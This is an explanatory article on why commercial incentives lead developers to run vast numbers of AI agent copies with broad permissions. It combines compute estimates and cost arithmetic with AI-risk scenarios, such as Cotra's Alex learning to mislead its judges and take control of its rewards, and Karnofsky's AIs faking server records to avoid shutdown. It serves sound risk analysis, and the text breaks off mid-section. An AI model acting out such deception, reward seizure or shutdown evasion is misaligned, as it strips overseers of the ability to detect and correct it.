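# Commercial incentives that push developers to give AI systems more compute, copies and autonomy

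## What is the claim that developers would supply a misaligned AI with copies and compute?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) earn money by running their models, and most ways to earn more involve running them at larger scale, with more copies at once, more computing time for each and fewer pauses for human approval. Some writers on AI risk argue that if a model had aims its developer would reject, the developer would already have given it, for commercial reasons, much of what it needed to pursue them. On this view, the model would not have to steal computers or copy itself onto other people's. Other writers answer that the company owns the machines, decides what each copy may do and can stop any of them, so the extra copies make the company stronger, not the model.

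A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through *training*, in which the model predicts text and other data, then attempts tasks, while software adjusts the weights toward whatever scores well. *Inference* means running the finished model to produce output. Both use *compute*, meaning computing hardware and running time. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running it for one session, and one set of weights can serve as many parallel sessions as the hardware allows. Each running session is a *copy*, or instance. A company with enough hardware can therefore add a copy just by starting one, whereas to add an engineer it has to find and hire someone.

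An *agent* is a copy that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a cloud account. A copy that logs in to a billing program, finds a fault, changes the code and runs the tests is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the likely fault is not. *Permissions* are what an agent can technically do, such as change code, start jobs or spend money. *Autonomy* is how much it does between one human decision and the next. An agent can have broad permissions but little autonomy, for example if it has access to a company's servers but has to ask before each command. An agent's *oversight* is the people and software that detect, block or reverse its actions. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its new models on its own code and experiments, often before the public sees them. It is especially important here because the weights and the training software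 are on the developer's own systems.

A *misaligned* system pursues aims that its developer did not intend and would reject. This is different from being bad at the job. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a long report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates the difference with a program that trades shares. If the program loses money because it misjudged a price, it pursued the right aim and failed, so the failure was not misalignment. The report also compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. An employee who steals can still give excellent presentations, and much of the worry about deployment depends on misaligned systems likewise being able to do their jobs well.

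The argument draws on a comparison with conquest. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that a small force with a modest edge in technology and cunning can sometimes take over a far larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use the Aztec example in their book on AI, according to *The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator.) A critic can object that Cortés drew on a home society. Fitch (2004), in *The Narvaez Expedition*, describes how the governor of Cuba sent over a thousand soldiers with artillery to arrest Cortés, who beat them and took the survivors into his own army. Before the final siege, Cortés wrote that "ships had come with horses, men and arms", in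 a passage quoted in *New perspectives on the conquest of Mexico*. Kokotajlo acknowledges the reinforcements but argues that the conquests were more or less complete without help from home. Still, Cortés received men and horses from Spanish society, and an AI has no such society behind it. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described the picture he was arguing against, in which an AI appears in a laboratory with hardly any resources and needs godlike powers to get further. The reply to the critic is that the laboratory fills Spain's role, because it buys the hardware and starts the copies for its own reasons.

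### The argument, step by step

Several authors have each supplied a part of the argument. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Agents that can carry out long and difficult tasks are profitable.
2. Firms will therefore run a great many of them, with broad permissions.
3. A misaligned agent can look good enough to deploy.
4. Copies of that agent share its aims.
5. Together the copies command enough resources to matter.

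If all five premises hold, a misaligned system ends up with large resources without having taken any of them.

The premises about profit and appearances draw most heavily on Carlsmith's report, which divides the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims. One is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. Another claim is that it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but are still "at least superficially attractive to deploy".

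Carlsmith deliberately uses the word "incentive" loosely. If people want tables and the cheapest way to make them is with flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay more for tables that did not burn. Similarly, a firm might end up with a system that understands its own strategic position without wanting one, because the cheapest way to get a competent worker is to train a general planner on large amounts of text about the world. He also allows that planning might emerge in a sufficiently optimised system without anyone intending it. But he puts most weight on the usefulness of planning. Designing a product, running an experiment and winning a campaign all involve choosing actions by their likely results, so a system that cannot do this leaves much of the work undone.

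He acknowledges reasons to doubt that planning agents will be uniquely useful. Many valuable tasks, such as translation, did not seem to need planning, and specialised tools often beat general ones. In his view, people also have a quite poor track record of predicting that a machine will need some human ability to do some human task. He would find it a substantial comfort if planning agents turned out not to be uniquely useful. That was a real possibility in 2021, when AI systems mostly did not plan, but there is less reason for comfort now that developers sell agents.

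Carlsmith's report gives less attention to why firms would run many copies of a profitable system and grant them broad permissions, though it does include the reasoning. A firm can keep a check on its systems by giving people some of the sub-tasks. But as the systems get faster, each human step delays more work, and Carlsmith expects pressure to remove those steps. He does not say how far that pressure would go.

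### Why a firm would deploy a misaligned agent

Carlsmith devotes a chapter to why a company might deploy a misaligned AI, even though no sensible company would deploy one it expected to turn on it. The decision-makers may have tested the system thoroughly and found nothing wrong. A system that understands what its testers are looking for, and would gain influence from deployment, has a reason to behave well until it is deployed. A system might also behave well in testing but misbehave when it later encounters something new. Even if the decision-makers suspect a problem, they might deploy the system because it can still make money, at least for a while. They might think they can contain the problem, or expect it to show up only rarely and on a small scale.

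Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimps live in a laboratory and produce vaccine designs, cancer drugs and business plans in return for food and entertainment. They do not want to help anybody, and everyone knows that they would take power for themselves in some circumstances. He thinks people would use them anyway and gradually give them influence outside the laboratory, because of a pandemic or because a rival firm has started using them. The example is useful because it shows how the value of the chimps' work could lead people to give them influence even if the chimps fooled no one.

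AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives a commercial example in describing the position it criticises. An advanced AI system told to maximise a company's revenue may make the company money for some time before it has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm everyone else. Until then, the company would see no reason in its accounts to stop using the system.

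Market pressure pushes developers to fix faults that make a model hard to sell, such as insulting users or deleting a customer's entire codebase. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) expects fairly basic methods to fix these faults. But she worries that the same methods leave the larger risk untouched, because they reward a model for seeming safe to the people who check it. Market pressure does not help with a disposition that shows itself only when the model could get away with acting on it, because such a disposition does not block a sale.

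### Magma and Alex

Cotra's essay also contains the fullest account of how the premises would work together, a story about an imaginary company called Magma. Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist or engineer could do from a desk. Alex attempts many kinds of tasks and is rewarded based on people's judgments of the results or on automatic scores that people have chosen. At this stage Alex runs on Magma's own servers without live access to the internet, and the engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an older version.

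Human judges make systematic mistakes, so sometimes the answer that flatters or misleads them earns the highest reward. Cotra argues that a capable enough Alex would learn to give such answers in those cases and to behave impeccably otherwise. Magma's staff look for bad behaviour, penalise what they find and test again, until they can't devise a test that reveals any more.

Then Magma deploys Alex. Cotra imagines "hundreds of thousands or millions" of copies, connected to the internet and working on whatever matters to Magma's profits, such as computer chips, robots and software for training AI. More efficient hardware lets Magma run more copies on the same budget, and profit from any source can buy more hardware. The copies also do research on AI itself, which makes each copy cheaper to run or better at its job. Magma makes Alex more powerful by reinvesting, though nobody there decides to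 strengthen it against the company.

As the pace picks up, Magma's researchers can no longer tell whether a particular decision was good, so they rely on coarse signs, such as whether profits are rising. Cotra concludes that Alex's best plan eventually changes. While people were firmly in control, the way to earn reward was to give them what they wanted. Once they no longer are, Alex can expect more reward from taking permanent control of the rewards. If Alex has picked up some other aim instead, most of the possible aims would also favor taking control.

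She openly assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that its training method keeps working as models grow, and that it takes only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She made the assumptions about Magma's haste and carelessness to see what would happen without special effort, as a baseline for discussing what that effort should be, and not because she believed them. She calls the scenario in its exact form very unlikely.

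Cotra does not imagine Magma trying to halt Alex's growth, "even if they could, which they may not be able to". When people catch an attempt to seize control, Magma penalises the behaviour and carries on, which she thinks is likely to teach Alex patience. The story is good evidence that a firm could build up a misaligned model without meaning to, through a series of decisions that each make business sense. It leaves open whether a firm that wanted to withdraw a model's copies could do so.

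### From many copies to power

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky 2022, Cold Takes) argues that enough copies of an AI could defeat humanity even if each had only roughly human-level ability. Earlier writers had tended to imagine a single system of overwhelming intelligence. Karnofsky thinks several hundred million copies would be enough, and he estimates that the first developer could run that many. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation with only an internet connection, which he would find alarming whether or not any of them was a genius.

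Karnofsky states this claim more bluntly than anyone else. Carlsmith mentions hacking, buying, renting and manufacturing as ways a misaligned system might get the compute to run more copies of itself. Karnofsky expects that people will, by default, provide most of the compute and copies themselves, making AI systems "incredibly numerous and powerful" because it is profitable. In his scenario, most of the systems behave well in the meantime, and the isolated ones that cause trouble don't lead anyone to stop using AI.

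His essay assumes that, "for some weird reason", AI systems would have hostile aims and their copies would act together, and it asks who would then win. It doesn't support the premises about appearances and shared aims, so a reader who doubts those premises can still accept all of his arithmetic. He also doesn't think that mass deployment is strictly necessary. He suggests that if people chose to run only a few systems, a single one that copied itself would face less competition for server space, and the situation might be worse.

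In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Christiano reaches a similar conclusion through a scenario that doesn't centre on Magma. In the route to catastrophe he considers most likely, AI systems are everywhere before anything goes wrong. They run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most of the code, make most of the trades and would fight any war that broke out. People find it hard to follow what is happening, so they judge the systems by results. They also leave most of the monitoring to other AI systems, because nothing else is fast enough.

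Christiano claims that ordinary deployment will bring the world to a point where AI systems acting together could disempower humanity, unless people deliberately deploy AI in some other way. From then on, he argues, the outcome depends on what the systems are trying to do. He does not regard reaching that point as a failure. It also happens in his optimistic futures, where the systems could disempower humanity but do not want to.

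One misbehaving system would not be much of a problem in such a world, since the others would oppose or report it. Christiano worries about correlated failure, where all of the most capable systems share a fault because they were trained in similar ways. Copies of a single model have identical weights, which may or may not give them common aims. He compares the situation to a revolt. As long as each system expects the rest to side with the humans, rebelling would fail and all of them behave. If something such as a war weakens that expectation, a few defections could lead to many more. He put the chance of such outcomes at "tens of percent" and called his conclusions somewhat speculative.

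In Cotra's story, a single firm provides the copies and compute and could in principle take them away. Christiano instead describes thousands of businesses that have each handed over part of their own operations, so taking it all back would mean stopping a large part of the economy.

### The owner's answer

One objection to the comparison with Cortés is that a developer supervises the copies and compute it supplies and can withdraw them. When the governor of Cuba, Cortés's immediate superior, wanted to stop him, he had to send a thousand men to Mexico. They lost, and the survivors joined Cortés. A developer can stop a copy by ending a process on a machine it owns or rents, and the copy has no territory or funds beyond what the developer permits. On this view, the comparison doesn't support the argument about reinforcements, because Cortés was dangerous to his own government as a result of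 being outside its control, while a commercial model does its profitable work under the developer's control.

Employers already hire workers who do not share their aims. Carlsmith, who holds the opposing view, gives the example of Bob, a contractor who is in it for the money. The client pays Bob for his work but does not give him access to the company bank account, and the law and other social pressures make theft not worth the risk. This arrangement does not require Bob's motives to improve. A defender of the developers can add that hiring a thousand Bobs would not give any of them access to the account. Likewise, if permissions hold, running more copies of an AI gets more work done without expanding what the copies can access.

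Commercial incentives also encourage restraint. Planes that nobody can make safe don't kill large numbers of people, because nobody flies in them. Carlsmith points out that if developers could not give house-cleaning robots the right aims, the likely result would be a struggling robot business rather than many cats killed by robots. Mistakes can also be very expensive. He cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A firm that runs a million AI agents for profit likewise has a financial reason to check whether they are stealing from it.

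Firms can also correct mistakes. A laboratory that notices one of its systems trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down. Bigger incidents would bring recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Carlsmith thinks all this might well be enough to prevent catastrophe. He put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later, but he still thought the argument would probably fail somewhere.

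*Against most AI risk analogies* objects to picturing AI systems as aliens or wild animals. The essay does not discuss Cortés, but its objection also applies to comparing AI systems with him, because his expedition arrived from outside with its purposes already formed. The essay predicts that AI systems will be "born directly into our society", where people will shape them for particular jobs, inspect them, choose among them, and tighten oversight as their influence grows. The conquest comparison leaves out this human role, since the Aztecs had no part in making Cortés. However, the essay expressly offers its account as an alternative picture and not as an argument, so it is weak support on its own. People can also select only for what they can see, and Cotra's Alex is the product of exactly this sort of inspection.

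Another doubt is whether an AI in this position would try to seek power at all. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic accounts of the risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the choice to seek power becomes much more complicated. Copies running on compute that the developer can withdraw would risk losing it by trying.

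### Where the two sides part

Neither side much disputes the number of copies or the claim that capable agents make money. They differ only in degree over permissions. A careful firm would give each agent only the access its task requires, and the argument depends only on many firms being less careful. Critics do dispute that a misaligned agent can look good enough to deploy, because they expect testing and customer complaints to remove such agents. Cotra and Carlsmith reply that this removes only the agents that misbehave where somebody can see it. Critics can also accept that every copy has the same weights but deny that copies doing different jobs for different people form a single party with a single purpose.

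But the critics object mainly to the last premise, and in particular to the word "command". A bus driver uses a bus, but the company still controls it and would notice fairly soon if the driver took it home. To show that an AI would command compute and not just use it, the argument must also assume that the owner would be unable to take the resources back, which is not among the five premises.

Karnofsky agrees that people could unplug the servers and that this "would make life harder" for AI systems bent on taking over. If their intentions became obvious, he says, humans could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AI systems in his scenario therefore need somewhere safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or exploit security holes to fake the records, so that a company believes its machines are working for it when they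 are not. He thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find a way. But even on his account, a misaligned system needs more than the compute it is supplied with commercially. It also has to secure compute against shutdown, which takes a step that the developer did not authorise and might catch.

The proponents dispute three assumptions behind the owner's answer. The first is that the owner would notice in time. Christiano's point about deterrence is a reason to doubt this, because if every model behaves well while the off switch works, good behaviour is poor evidence of what a model would do if the switch failed. The second is that limits which hold today will hold against more capable systems. Carlsmith says that if Bob were better at hacking, the client might fail to keep him out of the account and never know it. The third is that the owner would be willing to withdraw the copies.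 That means giving up what they earn, possibly on no more than a suspicion, and Carlsmith uses his chimpanzee example to suggest that people may keep using something they strongly suspect is dangerous.

Both sides make claims about how companies behave, which can be checked in a way that claims about a future Alex cannot. Christiano told his audience that if the failures he described were real, he expected clear experimental evidence of them in advance. The owner's side can point to evidence about what an agent's permissions exclude, who reads its logs, and how much revenue is lost when someone stops the copies.

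## How many copies can developers run, and when does running them pay?

The number of copies a developer can run is roughly its available compute divided by the compute each copy uses. *Counting AGIs*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, bases most of its estimates on the hardware needed to train a model, which the developer can switch to inference once training ends. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, reasoned this way in 2024 when he wrote that the resources for training a powerful future model could run "millions of instances of it". The result can range from tens of thousands of copies to hundreds of millions, depending on the type of model.

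### Several hundred million copies

In a footnote to the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 somebody builds a single system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and treats it as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to pay for more hardware.

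This is a forecast about a hypothetical system. Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by Cotra on how much compute such a system might need. He assumes that running it takes a tenth of the compute in her central estimate. Substituting her figure alone would give 30 million copies. But he also assumes that the system arrives early, and so that its training run is fairly modest. He says her central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies than his.

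The answer is also in copy-years, so it doesn't show how many copies could run at once. *Counting AGIs* gives about 100 days as a common length for a training run. Hardware that performed 10³⁰ operations in that time could run more than a billion of Karnofsky's copies at once.

### The same division for a present-day model

Today's language models read and write in *tokens*, which are pieces of words averaging about three quarters of a word. To produce one token, the hardware does about one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's *parameters*, the individual numbers that make up its weights. A model with N parameters thus needs about 2N operations per token. Training on a token costs about three times as much, because the software runs the model forwards and then works backwards to find how each weight should change, and the backward step costs about twice as much as the forward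 one. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the same compute could produce

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

The compute used to train a model is enough to generate three tokens of output for every token of training data. This ratio is the same for large and small models because model size cancels out.

If the training data come to 15 trillion tokens, the compute used for training could instead generate 45 trillion tokens of output. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second nonstop produces about 1.58 billion tokens in a year, so the training compute would run about 28,500 copies for a year. That is comparable to the workforce of a large company, and about one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies. By this formula, a developer would need more than 150 quadrillion tokens of training data to reach his figure.

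Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could be run. His figure is higher partly because he assumed that each copy would write only 10 tokens a second, and partly because he counted copies running at once on hardware that had trained the model in 115 days. At 50 tokens a second, his estimate would have been 60,000. Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which gave him 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. In the formula above, this increase comes entirely from the extra data.

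A copy running at 50 tokens a second may not work faster than a person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or a little over 8 tokens a second. By that measure, the copy thinks about six times as fast as a person. But the paper also reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, the copy would need between 33 minutes and five and a half hours for such a task.

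### What the division leaves out

The largest omission is hardware that was not used for the training run. Epoch AI estimated that, when GPT-5 was its leading model, OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models and generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, it would produce the example's 45 trillion tokens in less than three days. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that daily output equals about 4.4 million copies running around the clock, more than 150 times the 28,500 copies in the example.

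Epoch AI estimated that the same output was equivalent to about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how many tokens a day's human work is worth. An estimate based on the speed of human thought gives 80 million workers, while one based on the tokens GPT-5 used on the software tasks gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI also tried the older method of dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the brain's, and got only about 100,000. These figures cover only tasks the models could already do, so they don't mean that OpenAI could replace that many employees.

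The formula also covers only training on a fixed stock of text. Developers now have models attempt tasks during training, and generating those attempts is inference. A developer that trains this way needs more compute than 6ND, so it can run more copies when training ends.

Other omitted factors lower the number. An agent reads much more than it writes, because at each step it has to take in the instructions, the files and what it has done so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (spring 2026) models agents' requests as 25,000 or even 128,000 tokens of reading for 1,000 of writing. Keeping intermediate results in memory avoids recalculating them for text the agent has already read, but the memory fills up, and the processors spend time waiting for data from it.

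The cost of adding a copy depends on how many already share the hardware. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can produce the next token, and one fetch can serve every session running on it. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with freely available weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. When each request contains 8,000 tokens of input, the rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 sessions share it. Beyond that, the processors are fully busy and each additional session slows the others. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit is 130 sessions. A developer can therefore add a copy for very little until the rack reaches its limit, after which the new copy takes capacity from other sessions.

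Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's newest generation of chips in late 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is enough to run between 10 million and 400 million copies.

The number of copies a developer can run also depends on the type of chip. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how many agents hardware can sustain when each must reach a minimum speed, such as 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. In Nvidia's results, published in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, one GB300 chip sustained 57.5 agents and one older H200 chip sustained 1.4. That gap is much larger than the difference in the chips' raw arithmetic speeds. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in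 one year* that compute alone grew only 2.6-fold in that year. Counting only arithmetic operations therefore underestimates how fast the number of possible agents is growing.

### The hardware of 2025 to 2027

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) used the supply of memory chips, rather than training runs, to estimate how many AI agents could run at once. AI processors need a fast, expensive kind of memory called high-bandwidth memory, and its makers can't keep up with orders, so memory limits how many processors anyone can build. Li and Bye used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-class chips could be built, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

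Li and Bye estimate that developers could run 33 million to 171 million agents at the same time using the most capable models of 2026, a range that also appears in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, against 40 for a full-time employee, so Li and Bye equate the agents' working hours with those of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound.

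These numbers are much closer to Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million than the 28,500 was. For top models, they range from about a tenth to about half of his figure, and they are for the end of 2027 rather than 2036. But he was describing one company with a system that could do any intellectual work, while Li and Bye count the whole industry's chips, which run models that can't. They compare hours worked and don't claim that the hours are equally good. They also warn that delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips idle for a while.

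In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) had expected a more concentrated deployment, with a single leading company using 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people working without a break. The number of copies alone does not determine how hard they are to supervise. A small number of very fast copies may be easier to supervise than a huge number of slow ones, or harder, since a person has a fiftieth of the time to react.

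Developers also need customers for all this work. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, assuming that only 20% of the compute goes to inference that earns revenue and that customers pay current prices. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, which is already faster than any company of their size has managed, it will reach a yearly rate of only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So the companies are building for even faster growth, or some of them are building too much. The estimate also depends heavily on prices. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. If that continues, developers could sell all the work and still take in far less than $2.6 trillion.

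### When another copy pays

A developer doesn't run copies because it can. It has a reason to run one more if the work it gets back is worth more than everything it gives up:

value of accepted work > running cost + review + expected loss from failures + best other use of the chips.

Only accepted work counts, since a code change that an engineer rejects is worth nothing. Review is the time people spend checking the work. The expected loss is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by what it would cost the firm. The last item applies because a chip running an internal agent can't serve a customer in the same hour. A business that rents its AI from a developer doesn't need to count this item separately, because the rental price already covers it.

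According to Epoch AI, an hour of debugging by a software engineer cost $50 to $100, and the tokens for GPT-5 to do the same task cost $1 to $10. A rough example based on these figures uses an engineer who costs $80 an hour and a session that customers would pay $10 for. Of that $10, $3 covers the developer's running costs and $7 is profit. The other numbers are invented. The firm accepts 60% of the agent's work, an engineer spends 15 minutes checking each piece, and one task in a thousand causes a fault that costs the firm $5,000 to fix.

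| Per task | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of accepted work (60% of $80) | $48 |
| Running cost | $3 |
| Review (15 minutes at $80 an hour) | $20 |
| Expected loss to the firm ($5,000 ÷ 1,000) | $5 |
| Profit forgone on a paying customer | $7 |
| Net gain | $13 |

The copy is profitable, and token costs are a small part of the reason. Review costs twice as much as the firm could charge a customer for the compute. If the firm accepted only 40% of the work, the value would fall to $32 a task and the copy would lose $3 on each. The same rule applies to each additional copy. A firm gives its first agents the most valuable jobs, and by the time only $50 tasks are left, the copy in this example is no longer profitable. To justify running millions of copies, a firm would therefore need millions of sufficiently valuable jobs as well as cheap compute.

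Suppose the same fault also does $45,000 of damage to people outside the firm, for example by exposing their data. Spread over a thousand tasks, that is $45 a task, more than three times the firm's gain, so the world would be better off without the copy. But the firm's calculation doesn't change unless the firm bears some of the damage through a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers. If it expects to pay for a tenth of the damage, its costs rise by $4.50 a task and it still profits. It would stop running the copy only if it expected to pay for nearly 30%.

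Courts and angry customers can do much to deter developers from causing small faults. They are worse at deterring a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Its managers may still hold back because they would suffer the catastrophe too, but that motive doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

Some tasks pass the test easily. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 466* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of the programs in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR, which evaluates AI models, believe the job would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. Even two weeks at $80 an hour would cost $6,400. Review costs almost nothing here because a computer can compare the new program's output with the original's. Most work can't be checked this way, and even MirrorCode's 25 programs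 include 8 that no model fully solved.

The time people spend waiting is another reason to add copies. In Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), a software consultant describes spending too much of his time waiting for a single coding agent to finish. He could sensibly manage two or three at once from a terminal. Then a client, the hedge fund Situational Awareness, showed him its own tool, which runs anywhere from 2 to more than 100 copies of Claude on one machine and lets them talk to each other. Once the tool handles the coordination, the user's attention is scarcer than the agents' work, so it makes sense to run more agents than strictly necessary so that he always has something to review. The fund has a large stake in Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral judge of how many copies a programmer needs. But OpenAI's staff work in a similar way, and by June 2026, according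 to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, its heaviest users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

A much larger run had no customer. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents for 88 hours to find a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents processed 130 billion tokens at a cost of more than $40 million, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next*. If all of them ran throughout, each processed about 41 tokens a second and cost about $45 an hour, close to what Epoch AI assumed for the cheaper type of engineer. The prize for solving the problem is only $1 million, so OpenAI presumably valued the result as a demonstration of what its next model could do, a benefit that outsiders can't put a price on.

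### Paying for the capacity

The rule changes once a company has committed to paying for the hardware. If the chips in the example would otherwise stand idle, the $7 of forgone profit disappears and the copy gains $20 a task. Work worth $50 an hour, which didn't pay before, now does. A developer with idle data centres will therefore look for more work for agents to do, including less valuable work.

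Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

Spending on this scale makes sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast. The leading developers' revenue has lately been growing even faster, at fivefold a year. If revenue growth falls well below spending growth, a developer will have a strong reason to sell more agents, longer runs and new uses, whether or not anyone there thinks they are needed.

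That pressure is mostly in the future. Epoch AI noted that in spring 2026 Anthropic was trying to limit demand by cutting customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraging them to use its models at other times.

### What limits the number of copies

In the spring of 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. It measured demand by rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. It also cited reports that Apple lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, nearly half a day's pay at the $80 wage above. In November Epoch AI still said demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

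Agents make the shortage of memory worse. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of the agents' tokens came from rereading text. Storing that text takes up the same scarce memory that limits how many chips the industry can build.

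Better models could make compute even more expensive. In the next issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, Clark relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If one H100 chip could run an engineer as good as a human one, it ought to rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price, because that is what companies pay engineers. In the example above, if a customer were willing to pay $30 for the session instead of $10, the firm's $13 gain would become a $7 loss. High prices would move copies from low-value work to high-value work rather than leave chips idle, and Patel expects short AI-generated videos to be among the first uses to disappear. This is compatible with Stewart's point about falling prices, because smaller models keep catching up with what last year's largest could do, while access to the newest ones becomes more expensive.

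It is less clear whether there will be enough worthwhile work for all the agents. Li and Bye call this the key uncertainty and mention a possible glut. Epoch AI tried six recent models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Work of that quality can still be useful, but someone has to find the mistakes, and review was already the largest cost in the example.

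Running more copies doesn't always help. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes trading strategies and software that the model cannot change decides whether to accept them. Most of the strategies failed. One passed two rounds of tests with a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of nearly 3, then scored 0.26 on data that the software had held back for a single final check. A firm that ran a thousand agents on the same search would get many more strategies that scored near 3 in early tests, and it would need fresh data to find out which of them would do as badly as this one.

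## Why do developers and customers let AI agents act without asking?

Checking an agent's finished work was the largest cost in the worked example above. Approving its steps along the way also takes time, because the agent has to wait for a person to answer. An approval that takes ten seconds to give can hold up a job for an hour if the person is in a meeting.

### The arithmetic of waiting

*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process. Suppose people must still do a share h of the original work, and an agent does the rest s times as fast as they would have. The whole job then runs faster by a factor of

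1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

Suppose a job would take people 100 hours, and an agent works 20 times as fast as they do. If people must still do 20 hours of the work, the agent does the other 80 hours' work in 4, so the job takes 24 hours and is finished about 4.2 times as fast. If people do only 5 hours, the agent does the rest in 4.75, so the job takes 9.75 hours and is finished about 10.3 times as fast.

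| People's share of the work | Agent 2 times as fast | Agent 20 times as fast | Infinitely fast agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 16.8 | 100 |

If an agent works only twice as fast as a person, cutting people's share of the work from 20% to 5% speeds up the whole job only a little. If the agent works 20 times as fast, the same cut more than doubles the job's speed. Firms therefore gain more from removing human steps as models improve, even if nobody at the firm becomes more willing to take risks.

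Running several agents at once cuts some of the waiting, but only until checking their work fills the user's day. An engineer who reviews each piece of work for 15 minutes can get through 32 pieces in eight hours, however many agents are running.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

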